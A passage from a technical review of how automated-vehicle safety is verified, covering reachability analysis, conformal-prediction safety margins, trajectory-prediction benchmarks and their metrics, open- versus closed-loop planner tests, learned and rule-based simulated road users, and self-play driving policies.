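If the oncoming car in the left-turn example, 90 metres from the crossing point at 59 km/h, can accelerate at up to 4 m/s², it could reach the crossing point in about 3.8 seconds, travelling at 113 km/h by then. It could also arrive at any later moment, or stop on the crossing point and stay there. An automated car that needs 4.5 seconds to clear the junction therefore has to wait, even though the time to collision is 5.5 seconds.

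Engineers make the sets smaller by removing illegal behaviour. If the speed limit is 60 km/h and the oncoming driver obeys it, the oncoming car can arrive no earlier than about 5.4 seconds, and the turn becomes possible. The proof then no longer covers a driver who exceeds the limit to get through the junction first.

The size of a reachable set depends on how engineers remove illegal behaviour from it. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a road with a no-passing sign as its example. Cutting the forbidden areas out of the reachable set leaves a region that is still too large, because it includes positions a car could reach only by first breaking the rule. Calculating the region from the car's movement makes it smaller while still containing all the legal behaviour. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model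 makes the driving decisions and reachability analysis checks them, but the guarantee covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and models.

A planner that avoids the whole reachable set also doesn't account for what the car's sensors will detect later. The two-branch planner in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* uses those later observations to choose which branch to follow. If the sensors fail just after the car has made a plan, it can't make that choice, and its only safe course is a path outside every reachable set known at that moment. The paper therefore still suggests reachability analysis for the emergency manoeuvre that brings a car to its minimal risk condition.

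### Margins taken from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the safety margin from the errors in earlier forecasts, so nobody has to choose a limit on other road users' behaviour. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) used it to plan a car's path among pedestrians.

The engineers take any prediction model and a set of recorded trajectories that they didn't use to train it. For each recording, they measure the distance between where the model placed a pedestrian, say, two seconds ahead and where the pedestrian actually was. They sort the $K$ errors from smallest to largest, choose a failure probability $\delta$ that they will tolerate, and take the error in position

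$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

as the radius of a circle around future forecasts. With 99 errors and a tolerance of 5%, this is the 95th smallest. If the next pedestrian is drawn from the same population as the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it lands outside the circle at most 5% of the time. This holds for a bad model as well as a good one, since a bad model simply gets a larger circle. The planner then keeps the car outside every circle, plus an ordinary safety distance.

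The researchers divided the tolerated failure probability among the time steps to cover a whole drive. In a test in the CARLA driving simulator, they allowed 5% over 30 steps, so each radius was the second largest of 1,500 errors. In 100 runs through an intersection with four pedestrians, the car broke its safety distance once, where the guarantee allows five. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test, because the researchers let the planner relax the distance when it had no other solution. A 5% failure rate is far too high for a public road. A tolerance of one failure in a million runs of the same length would need at least 30 million recorded trajectories, because with fewer the method returns an infinite radius.

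Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the car's own movements don't change what others do. They consider this approximately true if the car drives conservatively, and acknowledge that it can fail when the car comes too close to a pedestrian. The assumption fails badly in the left turn, because if the car always waited while the data was recorded, the data contains no prediction errors for drivers it cut across.

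### When the margin changes the behaviour

Collecting new recordings with the car's new plan doesn't fully solve the problem, because the radius affects the plan, the plan affects how people behave, and their behaviour changes the errors used to set the radius. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), Binny and Dixit run the planner, collect the errors, update the radius part of the way towards its new value, and repeat until the radius stops changing.

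The tests used simulated vehicles that react to each other. With two vehicles, a margin calculated only once was too cautious. Forecasts missed 0.3% of the time when the target allowed 15%, and the car reached its goal without a collision in only 90.5% of runs, partly because the vehicles sometimes deadlocked. Repeating the calibration and retraining the prediction model each time raised this to 97%, but collisions rose from none to 1.5%. With three vehicles, all using such margins, a margin calculated once was far too small, and forecasts missed 40.4% of the time against a target of 10%. With repeated calibration, they missed 7.1% of the time and there were no collisions. The same change in behaviour can therefore make an old margin too large in one setting and too small in another, so a maker can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

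The guarantee applies only once the loop has settled, and it may not settle. When Binny and Dixit kept the prediction model fixed and ran more rounds, the margins began to change again. The first round also had many collisions because the vehicles ignored one another, so nobody could collect that data on a street.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, wanted a guarantee for every round. They start with a radius large enough to be safe, measure the errors under the current plan $\pi_j$, and add a margin for the change to the next plan:

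$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$$

Here $q_j$ is the radius that the latest errors justify, and $\beta$ is the most that other people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the car's plan, which depends on the radius. Suppose a one-metre change in the radius alters the plan enough to move a pedestrian by at most half a metre. If the old radius was 2 metres and the new errors justify 1 metre, the next radius is about 1.33 metres. The car therefore drives less cautiously in steps small enough for the guarantee to carry over.

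In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this method kept its target coverage of 90% and settled at a radius of about 0.78 metres. With a single calibration, the radius was about 0.54 metres and the pedestrian almost always left the predicted region. Leaving the region did not necessarily mean a collision, because the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car and the forecast ignored this.

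*CoCoNav* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee. Its planner, designed for robots in crowds, adjusts its margins as it moves and bounds the share of forecasts that miss over the long run. A car could meet a 5% bound of this kind even if every forecast it made during left turns missed, as long as those were less than 5% of all its forecasts. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman and Deshmukh, 2026) addresses a different kind of change, in traffic density, visibility or social norms. It uses a generative model to simulate the new conditions and a wider margin to allow for the model's errors.

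For the left turn, $\beta$ is the hardest quantity to justify. It exists only if a small change in the car's plan always changes what others do only slightly. But if the car creeps forward another half metre, that may cause an oncoming driver to brake instead of carrying on, which puts them more than 20 metres from where they would otherwise have been. If drivers react this way, no finite $\beta$ is correct. A maker could estimate a large $\beta$ from observed drivers, but the car would then change its plan very slowly, and the simulated pedestrian study used 1,000 runs for each change.

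## Prediction tests on recorded traffic

Conformal prediction turns forecast errors into safety margins, but engineers more commonly use these errors to rank prediction models. They run each model on recorded traffic, compare its forecasts with what people did next, and prefer the model with the smaller error. The test needs few resources and uses the behaviour of real people, and anyone with the same recordings can repeat it. But an automated vehicle uses forecasts to choose its own actions, and a model with a smaller error can lead it to choose worse ones.

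### How a prediction model works

A typical prediction model works from a track of each road user's recent movement, a map of the lanes, crosswalks and stop signs, and the state of the traffic lights, rather than from camera images. The vehicle's detection step, also called perception, produces the tracks.

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. It holds more than 100,000 scenes from six US cities, each 20 seconds long. Most traffic drives straight at a steady speed, so the researchers searched a far larger archive for merges, unprotected turns and close encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. In the tests, a model uses one second of history to forecast the next eight seconds.

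In the main task, a model must predict six paths for each road user and give each path a probability. For an oncoming car, it might predict three paths in which the car drives through the junction at different speeds, two in which it brakes and one in which it turns off.

Separate forecasts of this kind can contradict each other. Suppose two cars approach the same crossing point and each is equally likely to go first. A model that treats them separately gives each car a 50% chance of going. Multiplying these chances gives a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, although in practice one nearly always goes and the other waits. A joint forecast avoids this by assigning probabilities to pairs of paths. The dataset therefore has a second, interactive task. *MotionLM* (2023) describes it as requiring six weighted joint futures for two interacting road users.

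Ettinger and colleagues trained the same simple network to predict road users' paths jointly and separately, and tested both versions on interacting pairs. At three seconds, both had an average error of 0.65 metres for vehicles. At eight seconds, when one driver's effect on another has had time to change their positions, the joint version's error was 3.81 metres and the separate version's was 4.16.

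Newer models build joint forecasts one time step at a time, as a language model builds a sentence word by word. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo model that divides movement into a fixed vocabulary of small displacements. At each time step, the model picks a displacement for each of eight road users, based on what all eight have done so far. If one car brakes, the car behind it can react a step later. Each run gives one possible future for the whole scene. The researchers ran the model 64 times per scene and grouped the results into 12 representative paths for each road user, each with a probability. Engineers can also use models of this kind to move the sim agents in a simulator.

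### How the tests score a forecast

The simplest score is the minimum average displacement error, or minADE. For one road user it is

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the recorded position at time step $t$, $s_t^k$ is the position on the model's $k$-th path, and $T$ is the number of steps. The formula averages the distance between the predicted and recorded positions along each path and keeps the smallest average. The joint version also averages over both road users, so a model scores well only if one of its predicted futures is accurate for both.

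Scoring only the best path ignores the probabilities, so a model that gave the correct path a 1% chance scores as well as one that gave it 90%. Allowing a model more guesses also improves the score, as Ettinger and colleagues showed by varying the number.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the predicted paths ends close enough to the recorded position. For a road user moving at 11 metres per second or more, the limits are 2 metres along the direction of travel and 1 metre to the side at three seconds, and 6 metres and 3 metres at eight seconds. The limits are half as large for slow road users.

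Mean average precision (mAP) does use the probabilities. The evaluators keep only the paths above a confidence threshold, then calculate the share of those paths that are correct by the miss-rate limits (precision) and the share of road users that have a correct path (recall). Only one path per road user can count as correct, and any others count as errors. Lowering the threshold gives a curve of precision against recall, and the area under the curve is the average precision. The evaluators calculate it for each of eight shapes of movement, such as straight, left turn and U-turn, and take the mean, so that rare movements count as much as common ones. In the experiment with more guesses, mAP stopped improving at three paths for the shorter forecasts and at six for the eight-second one.

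The table gives the scores that Ettinger and colleagues published with the dataset, for their best simple network at eight seconds.

| Road user | Separate forecast: minADE | Miss rate | mAP | Joint forecast: minADE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1.34 m | 24% | 0.24 | 2.46 m | 67% | 0.08 |
| Pedestrians | 0.64 m | 13% | 0.22 | 2.47 m | 89% | 0.00 |
| Cyclists | 1.29 m | 28% | 0.20 | 2.96 m | 89% | 0.01 |

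A forecast that assumed every vehicle would keep its present speed and direction was wrong by 11 metres on average, though it was allowed only one guess and the network was allowed six. The joint scores are poor partly because the researchers trained the network to make separate forecasts and combined them afterwards. All of these baselines date from 2021, and developers have since had much more data and computing power with which to improve on them.

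The recorded tracks are also more accurate than those a car produces on the road. Ettinger and colleagues made them with an offline system that used both past and future observations of each object, so that the test would measure prediction without perception errors. A car's own software cannot use future observations, so the benchmark measures how well a model predicts when it is given accurate positions for the road users around it.

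### A better score and a missed danger

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left, and the oncoming car yields in 90% of encounters and goes in 10%. Two models forecast the oncoming car's path.

| | Error when the car yields (90%) | Error when the car goes (10%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 m | 1.0 m | 0.91 m |
| Model B | 0.3 m | 5.0 m | 0.77 m |

Model B could have got its better score by making all six of its paths slight variations on yielding, which scores well nine times out of ten. Model A spread its paths over both outcomes, so it had fewer near either one.

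An average error of 5 metres understates the error at the end of the forecast, because the error grows with time. If a model expects the oncoming car to brake at 2 metres per second squared but the driver holds a steady speed, the forecast is 1 metre out after one second and 16 metres out after four. The average over those four seconds is a little over 5 metres.

A planner that relies on model B gets only forecasts in which the other car yields, so it pulls out in front of the one driver in ten who doesn't. With model A, it also gets forecasts in which the driver keeps going. In the payoff example used earlier, the planner needed about 99% confidence that the other driver would yield to pull out, so a forecast of 90% would make it wait.

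The other two metrics only partly solve the problem. At three and five seconds, an error of 5 metres along the lane counts as a miss, so the miss rate correctly puts model A ahead. At eight seconds the limit is 6 metres, and the same error passes. The miss rate also counts every miss equally. Suppose model C is accurate except in one out of nine yielding encounters, when it wrongly expects the car to keep going. Its miss rate is 10%, the same as model B's at three seconds, but its mistakes only make the automated car wait unnecessarily. Mean average precision has a similar weakness because it averages together cars that brake and cars that keep going, since both are moving straight.

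### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

One fix is to give more weight to errors that matter to the vehicle's plan. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, argued that such a metric should also work with any planner, be quick to compute and be easy to interpret. They learned a cost function from examples of driving, which scores a plan on factors such as progress, smoothness and distance from others. They based the weight on how much this cost changes when a forecast position shifts slightly.

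Their example is a simulated head-on encounter with two wrong forecasts of the other vehicle. Both have exactly the same average displacement error, but one veers into the automated vehicle's path and the other steers away from it. The sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the path that the other vehicle really took. The weight on each error is

$$1 + \max(0,\; g - g_{\text{true}})$$

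where $g$ is the sensitivity of the forecast and $g_{\text{true}}$ that of the real path. It comes to 1.33 for the forecast that veers in and 1 for the forecast that steers away. The weighted error of the first is therefore a third higher than that of the second (the paper gives the difference as 25%).

This version of the weight penalises false alarms but adds nothing to the error of the forecast that steers away, which underestimates the danger. Model B also underestimates the danger when it expects a car to brake and the car keeps going, so the weighted metric would still rank it first. For the left turn, the weight should depend on what the oncoming car did. If errors count $w$ times as much in the cases where the car keeps going, model A scores $0.81 + 0.1w$ and model B scores $0.27 + 0.5w$, so A has the lower, better score for any $w$ above 1.35. Failing to predict that a car will keep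 going surely deserves a higher weight than that, but the recordings don't determine the exact value.

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) sorts a leading prediction model's errors by how much each road user mattered to the plan, using nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. The model's most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most, and it did worst on road users of moderate importance. The paper also found that distance is a poor guide to importance, because the nearest people are often pedestrians on the pavement who have no effect on the plan.

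### Does a smaller error mean better driving?

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that predict more accurately also lead to better driving. They connected eight prediction models to two planners. The simplest model assumed that everyone keeps a constant speed, and the most complex were large neural networks. Each combination drove 50 scenarios per experiment in a simulator with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that react. The driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness. Because one of the planners hardly ever crashed, the researchers measured safety as the share of time spent more than a metre from anyone else. They had trained the models on nearly 60,000 scenarios from the same simulator, so any mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving score could not come from a difference between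 simulated and real traffic.

The error on recorded scenarios had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, models with larger errors tended to drive better, though that trend was not significant either. The researchers then measured each model's error while it was in use, with road users reacting to the car, and this error correlated strongly with driving performance. They calculated that the difference between the two ways of measuring explained 77.0% of the mismatch for one planner and 70.3% for the other. With only eight models those percentages are rough, but the effect is large.

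Tran and colleagues call this difference the dynamics gap. It arises because the car's plan changes the behaviour that the model is forecasting, the same loop that upsets conformal margins. The loop is missing from a recording because the car's behaviour is fixed.

Computing time also affected driving scores, although tests on recorded traffic usually do not penalize delay. When the simulator ran in real time, the constant-speed model, which takes about a millisecond, scored 0.753 with the better planner. A neural network that used the map and took 24 milliseconds scored 0.637. When the planner had thirty times as long to compute, the constant-speed model scored 0.761 and the network 0.742.

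A related mismatch affects tests of the planner itself. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues ran several planners through the *NuPlan* benchmark's open-loop and closed-loop tests, using 1,118 scenarios and scores from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, others replayed | Closed loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
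| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open (learned, ignores others) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules with a simple forecast) | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula more than twenty years old that follows the centre of the lane, speeds up towards a target and slows as the gap to the car in front shrinks. It had the worst open-loop score in the table but still drove better than the three learned planners from earlier work. The best open-loop score went to PDM-Open, a small network whose only inputs were the vehicle's recent motion and the centre line of its route. It had no information about other road users, so a high open-loop score can't show that a planner deals well with them.

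Cutting the Intelligent Driver Model's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 and lowered its reactive closed-loop score from 77 to 54. A developer who tuned the planner for its open-loop score on recorded traffic would have made it drive worse in the closed-loop test.

Forecasts were still useful. PDM-Closed simulates 15 variants of the rules against a forecast in which everyone keeps their present speed and direction, then chooses the best. Without the forecast, its reactive score fell from 92 to 86. The closed-loop scores have limits too, because the replayed vehicles are too aggressive and the reactive ones unrealistically passive, as Dauner and colleagues acknowledge. PDM-Closed also never changes lanes.

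### What changed with larger models

Baniodeh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about recorded tests in 2025. They trained 84 versions of their model, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving, nearly 800 times as much as in the public dataset. The error on recorded traffic fell steadily as the computing power used for training grew. They then gave the models a route to follow, briefly trained them to plan for the automated car alone, and ran them in a simulator where some road users replayed recordings and others reacted. Models trained with more computing power also failed in fewer scenarios.

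They attribute the earlier mismatch to other studies comparing models that differed in many ways at once, such as design, size and training objective. Within one family of models that differed only in scale, those that did better on recordings also drove better. This helps a developer decide whether to train a larger version of the same model, but it doesn't help a regulator compare two makers with different designs.

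The definition of failure also makes the agreement less surprising. A scenario failed if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver in the recording. The two progress conditions measure resemblance to the human driver, which the recorded test also rewards. The paper doesn't report collisions separately, so it's unclear how far they fell.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found the same mismatch when they combined leading prediction models with several planners. Higher accuracy on recordings did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases versions with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well as the originals or better. They tested predictors that feed a separate planner, whereas the Waymo network produced the plan itself, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also found that the consistency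 of a model's forecasts from one moment to the next matters, although it correlated only weakly with driving in the experiments of Tran and colleagues. Which faults in the forecasts matter probably depends on how the planner uses them.

Prediction error may also be approaching a floor that larger models cannot get below. In the Waymo study, the curve of error against computing power flattened at the high end, and a formula with an added constant fitted it much better than one without. The constant could represent error from human behaviour that no model can predict from the available information. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely comes from the limited size of the dataset, overlaps between training examples and the basic description of each scene that the model receives. If it does come from human unpredictability, a planner will always have to allow for several possible futures,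 however good the forecasts become.

Some newer systems, called end-to-end models, go from sensor data straight to the car's own path without a separate prediction step. Baniodeh and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues, who trained a family of these models on 30,000 hours of driving. Performance improved steadily with more data in both open and closed loop, and adding more rare situations helped a great deal. Such a system may contain no forecast of the oncoming driver to compare with the recording, in which case evaluators can only score the car's own path and lose a way of finding faults. If a car with a separate prediction step pulls out too early, an engineer can check whether it predicted that the other driver would yield, a question that comes up in several crash investigations.

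### The response that nobody recorded

Each recorded scene happened only once, so none of these scores can test a model's predictions of what would happen if the car acted differently. Suppose that in every recording with a gap of 5.5 seconds, the turning car waited and the oncoming car drove past at a steady speed. One model predicts that oncoming drivers never slow down. Another predicts that they keep their speed if the turning car waits and brake if it goes. Both models make the same forecasts for these recordings, so they get the same score on every metric. Their forecasts differ only if the car turns, and a planner that relies on the second model will make the turn.

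Other drivers in the recordings do sometimes turn at such a gap, and a model can learn from them. In a side experiment, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the road users around the test car, then tested how well they forecast the test car's movements. The models did reasonably well, and ten miles of observing others helped about as much as two or three miles of the test car's own driving. Training on other road users widens the range of actions in the data, but it doesn't remove the bias described earlier towards moments when the oncoming car was already slowing.

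The researchers also left out of the Waymo data every mile that the test car drove itself, even partly, so the recordings show how people respond to a car driven by a trained professional. If the ADS creeps forward more hesitantly than that driver, or brakes earlier, other people may respond differently, and the prediction error measured on the recordings won't include the effect of that difference.

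A company could collect better evidence by randomly varying its car's behaviour within limits it already considers safe, for example by edging forward half a second earlier in some encounters than in others. Because the timing would be random, any difference in how oncoming drivers responded would be due to the car. But the method covers only variations the company is willing to try on a public road, which exclude turning across a driver who may not brake.

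## Simulation with road users that react

In a simulator, engineers can run encounters that are too dangerous to try on a street, such as a turn across the path of a driver who may not brake. Whether the simulated driver brakes depends on how the engineers built it. They can replay a recording of a real driver, write a rule for the simulated driver to follow, or train a model on human driving. The same manoeuvre can end safely with one of these drivers and in a crash with another.

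### One cut-in, several simulated drivers

Suppose an automated car is travelling along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and needs to move into the next lane, where a faster car is approaching from behind at 30 metres per second. If the automated car moves over at once, the gap is 30 metres. A driver who takes a second to respond then has 25 metres in which to lose 5 metres per second, which requires braking at only 0.5 m/s², roughly what lifting off the accelerator provides. If the automated car waits five seconds, the gap is only 5 metres, and the same driver hits it before braking has any effect. A good test should therefore pass the prompt cut-in and fail the late one.

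If the engineers replay a recording in which the test car stayed in its lane and the faster car drove past, the replayed car holds its speed whatever happens in front of it. It runs into the automated car six seconds after the prompt cut-in, so a safe manoeuvre looks like a crash. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, say that replay heavily overstates how aggressive real drivers are.

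Replay can also make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe. Suppose that in the recording a human driving the test car moved over promptly, and the faster driver responded after a second by slowing gently to 25 metres per second. If a planner waits five seconds before moving over in the replay, the gap is 13 metres and the other car has almost matched its speed, so it merges without trouble. On a real road the faster driver would have had no reason to slow, because the test car would not have moved over yet, and the gap would be 5 metres. The test doesn't check whether the planner would have detected the smaller gap and stayed in its lane.

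The usual rule for simulated drivers is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which appeared earlier as a surprisingly strong planner. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which that gap is closing:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

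Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance covered in the time gap $T$ to the car in front, and an extra distance that grows with the closing speed. The further the actual gap falls below the desired one, the harder the car brakes.

With typical values (30 m/s for the desired speed, 1 and 2 m/s² for $a$ and $b$, 2 metres for the minimum gap and 1.5 seconds for the time headway), the desired gap in the prompt cut-in is 100 metres. The real gap is 30 metres, so the formula gives a braking rate of 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage and over twenty times what is needed to avoid a collision. After the late cut-in it gives 400 m/s². If the simulator caps braking at 8 m/s², the car behind still closes less than 2 metres of the gap before matching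 speeds, because the modelled driver responds instantly.

| Driver behind | Prompt cut-in | Late cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Person who responds after one second | Safe | Crash |
| Replay of a driver who never slowed | Crash | Crash |
| Replay of a driver who slowed | Safe | Safe |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Safe | Safe |

The simulation does not distinguish the good decision from the bad one with any of the simulated drivers. Montali and colleagues call rule-based drivers of this kind "overly accommodating and reactive".

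### The traffic in today's simulators

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds that existing tools concentrate on realistic graphics. The popular simulators SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move other vehicles by simple rules or by replay. These rules reproduce the broad features of traffic flow, but not the differences between individual drivers.

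*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested one driving policy in three simulators whose road users behave differently. CARLA's rule-based vehicles can change lanes, and it adds scripted events such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The reactive form of the *NuPlan* benchmark and Waymo's simulator, Waymax, both use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), but IDM vehicles follow the centre of the lane in NuPlan and the paths that recorded drivers took in Waymax.

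The choice of simulated traffic affects which planner scores higher. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles in *NuPlan* with learned ones and scored the same driving in both settings. Among IDM vehicles, the recorded human drive scored 75.9 out of 100 and a learned planner scored 83.2. Among learned vehicles, the human drive scored 94.3 and the planner 88.5. The learned vehicles probably stay closer to the recorded traffic, which favours the recorded drive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) varied the traffic more widely. On one set of scenarios, a learned planner scored 37.7 among replayed cars, 27.7 among IDM vehicles and 21.5 among simulated drivers with a cautious style.

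Rahmani and colleagues list requirements that simulated traffic would have to meet before such scores could be very informative. The simulated road users should respond plausibly when the tested car departs from the recording, remain stable over long runs, and interact consistently with other kinds of road user. The researchers found that earlier surveys had not covered these requirements together.

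### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

Learned sim agents should do better, because they are trained on human behaviour. Many, like the Waymo forecasting model described earlier, choose movements from a fixed vocabulary. Since 2023, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge has ranked sim agents by how closely they match recorded traffic.

An entrant's model produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users. The scorers take nine measurements from each version:

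- speed, acceleration, and the corresponding two measures for turning
- distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision
- distance to the road edge, and whether the road user leaves the road

For each measurement, the scoring method sorts the simulated values into bands and calculates how likely the recorded value was. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same band as the recorded speed, the recorded speed has a likelihood of 0.25. The final score is a weighted average over the nine measurements, with double weight for collisions and road departures.

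In the 2023 results, road users that kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287 for realism, and the best entry scored 0.645. Montali and colleagues also scored 32 copies of the recording itself, which got 0.722, and they treat that as the practical ceiling. The copies score below 1 because the scoring pools measurements from different moments, so a car whose speed varies doesn't match itself perfectly. The highest realism score therefore goes to pure replay, which can't react to anything.

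This happens because the entrant's model also controls the automated car, so the car never does anything the model didn't predict. Montali and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing entries against automated cars that the entrants don't control. They also warn that some entrants discarded simulated futures containing collisions, which can hide crashes the automated car caused.

### When the car departs from the recording

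*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the simulator does not control the automated car. The researchers took recorded scenes from the *NuPlan* data and ran a planner 16 times on each to produce alternative drives. They filtered out drives that were physically impossible, left the road, stayed too close to the recording or caused no conflict, then checked the rest by hand, which left 2,636 scenarios. In 937 the car follows roughly its recorded path at a different speed, in 900 it takes a different position across the road, for example by changing lanes, and in 799 it heads somewhere else.

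The simulated road users then have eight seconds to respond. If they replay the recording, at least one collides with the automated car in 83% of scenarios. A collision counts against a model only when the simulated driver is at fault, so the model doesn't lose points when the automated car hits a simulated car from behind.

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the same data and tested them under two protocols. Under the realism protocol, the model controls every vehicle, as in the Waymo challenge. Under the reactive protocol, the automated car follows its altered drive and the model controls only the other vehicles. The table gives the number of simulated vehicles at fault in collisions per 100 scenarios.

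| Model | Average distance from the recording (realism) | Collisions with the automated car (realism) | Collisions with the automated car (reactive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATK | 0.80 m | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 25.3 | 62.0 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 7.8 | 14.6 |

CATK, SMART and TrajTok choose movements from a vocabulary, VBD and CTG generate them by gradually removing noise (diffusion), and MTR is an ordinary prediction model used as a simulator. All six reacted far better than replay, which had 98 collisions per 100 scenarios. But the three vocabulary models had 11 to 15 times as many collisions when they no longer controlled the automated car. Some of the increase must come from harder encounters, since the researchers chose drives that force a conflict. The rest arises because a model that controls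 both cars can steer them around each other, whereas a simulator in use never controls the automated car.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic models do not necessarily react better. Their clearest evidence is MTR, which deviated most from the recordings but had less than a quarter of CTG's reactive collisions. Even so, MTR's reactions weren't good driving, because in 14% of its steps its vehicles turned more tightly than the researchers' limit for a feasible path. Their other example is much weaker, because CATK was more realistic than SMART but reacted only slightly worse, by about two collisions in roughly 375. However, the three most realistic of the six models also had the fewest reactive collisions.

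How often a model updates its plan from the current scene may matter more in practice. Updating more than once a second generally improved reactions, because the model took the automated car's behaviour into account sooner. In earlier work on the Waymo challenge, models scored better when they updated less often, since each update adds a little error and the challenge has no independently controlled car to react to. A developer who tunes sim agents for the realism score can therefore make them slower to react.

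In a scenario much like the cut-in example, the automated car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than the human did in the recording, and the car behind has to give way. The car behind slowed in time when TrajTok controlled it. With CATK it slowed too little and collided, and with CTG it kept close to its recorded path and drove into the automated car.

The benchmark rewards simulated drivers for avoiding the automated car whether or not a person could have done so. The IDM driver from the cut-in example would pass because it avoids both collisions, including the one that a human couldn't. The automated car also follows a fixed path, so the test covers only the simulated drivers' reactions. To use these models for validation, engineers would need to know how often real drivers fail to give way, which the score doesn't measure.

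### Learning to drive among copies

Self-play produces road users without recordings. A policy starts out driving badly in traffic made up of copies of itself and improves by trial and error. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained one this way in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometres.

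One network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. Each agent has its own settings for size, handling and how strongly it avoids collisions, running red lights and delay. This variety is meant to stand in for the many unknown kinds of behaviour on a real road. Most agents drive sensibly, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. An agent can't see the others' settings, so it has to cope with whatever they do.

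The trained policy beat specialised planners on the CARLA, *NuPlan* and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of them. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed 55.6% of these to the benchmark's IDM vehicles, which sometimes swerved into the tested car, and 41.7% to scenarios that began with vehicles already overlapping. They judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, though they were reviewing a policy they had developed. In long simulations among copies of itself, the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives the US human rate as one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. Comparing the two figures would favour the policy, because human drivers don't share the road with copies of themselves.

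Self-play has worked best in games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent also holds up against a weaker one. Driving is closer to the earlier crossing game, in which either car could go first. Suppose the copies settle on a rule that the car from the left goes first at an unmarked crossing. They could drive a billion kilometres together without a crash and still collide with a human who believes that the car from the right goes first. Random settings change how much weight each copy gives to avoiding a crash, but the copies can all still learn the same convention. *SPACeR* (2025) makes the same general point, that policies trained for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

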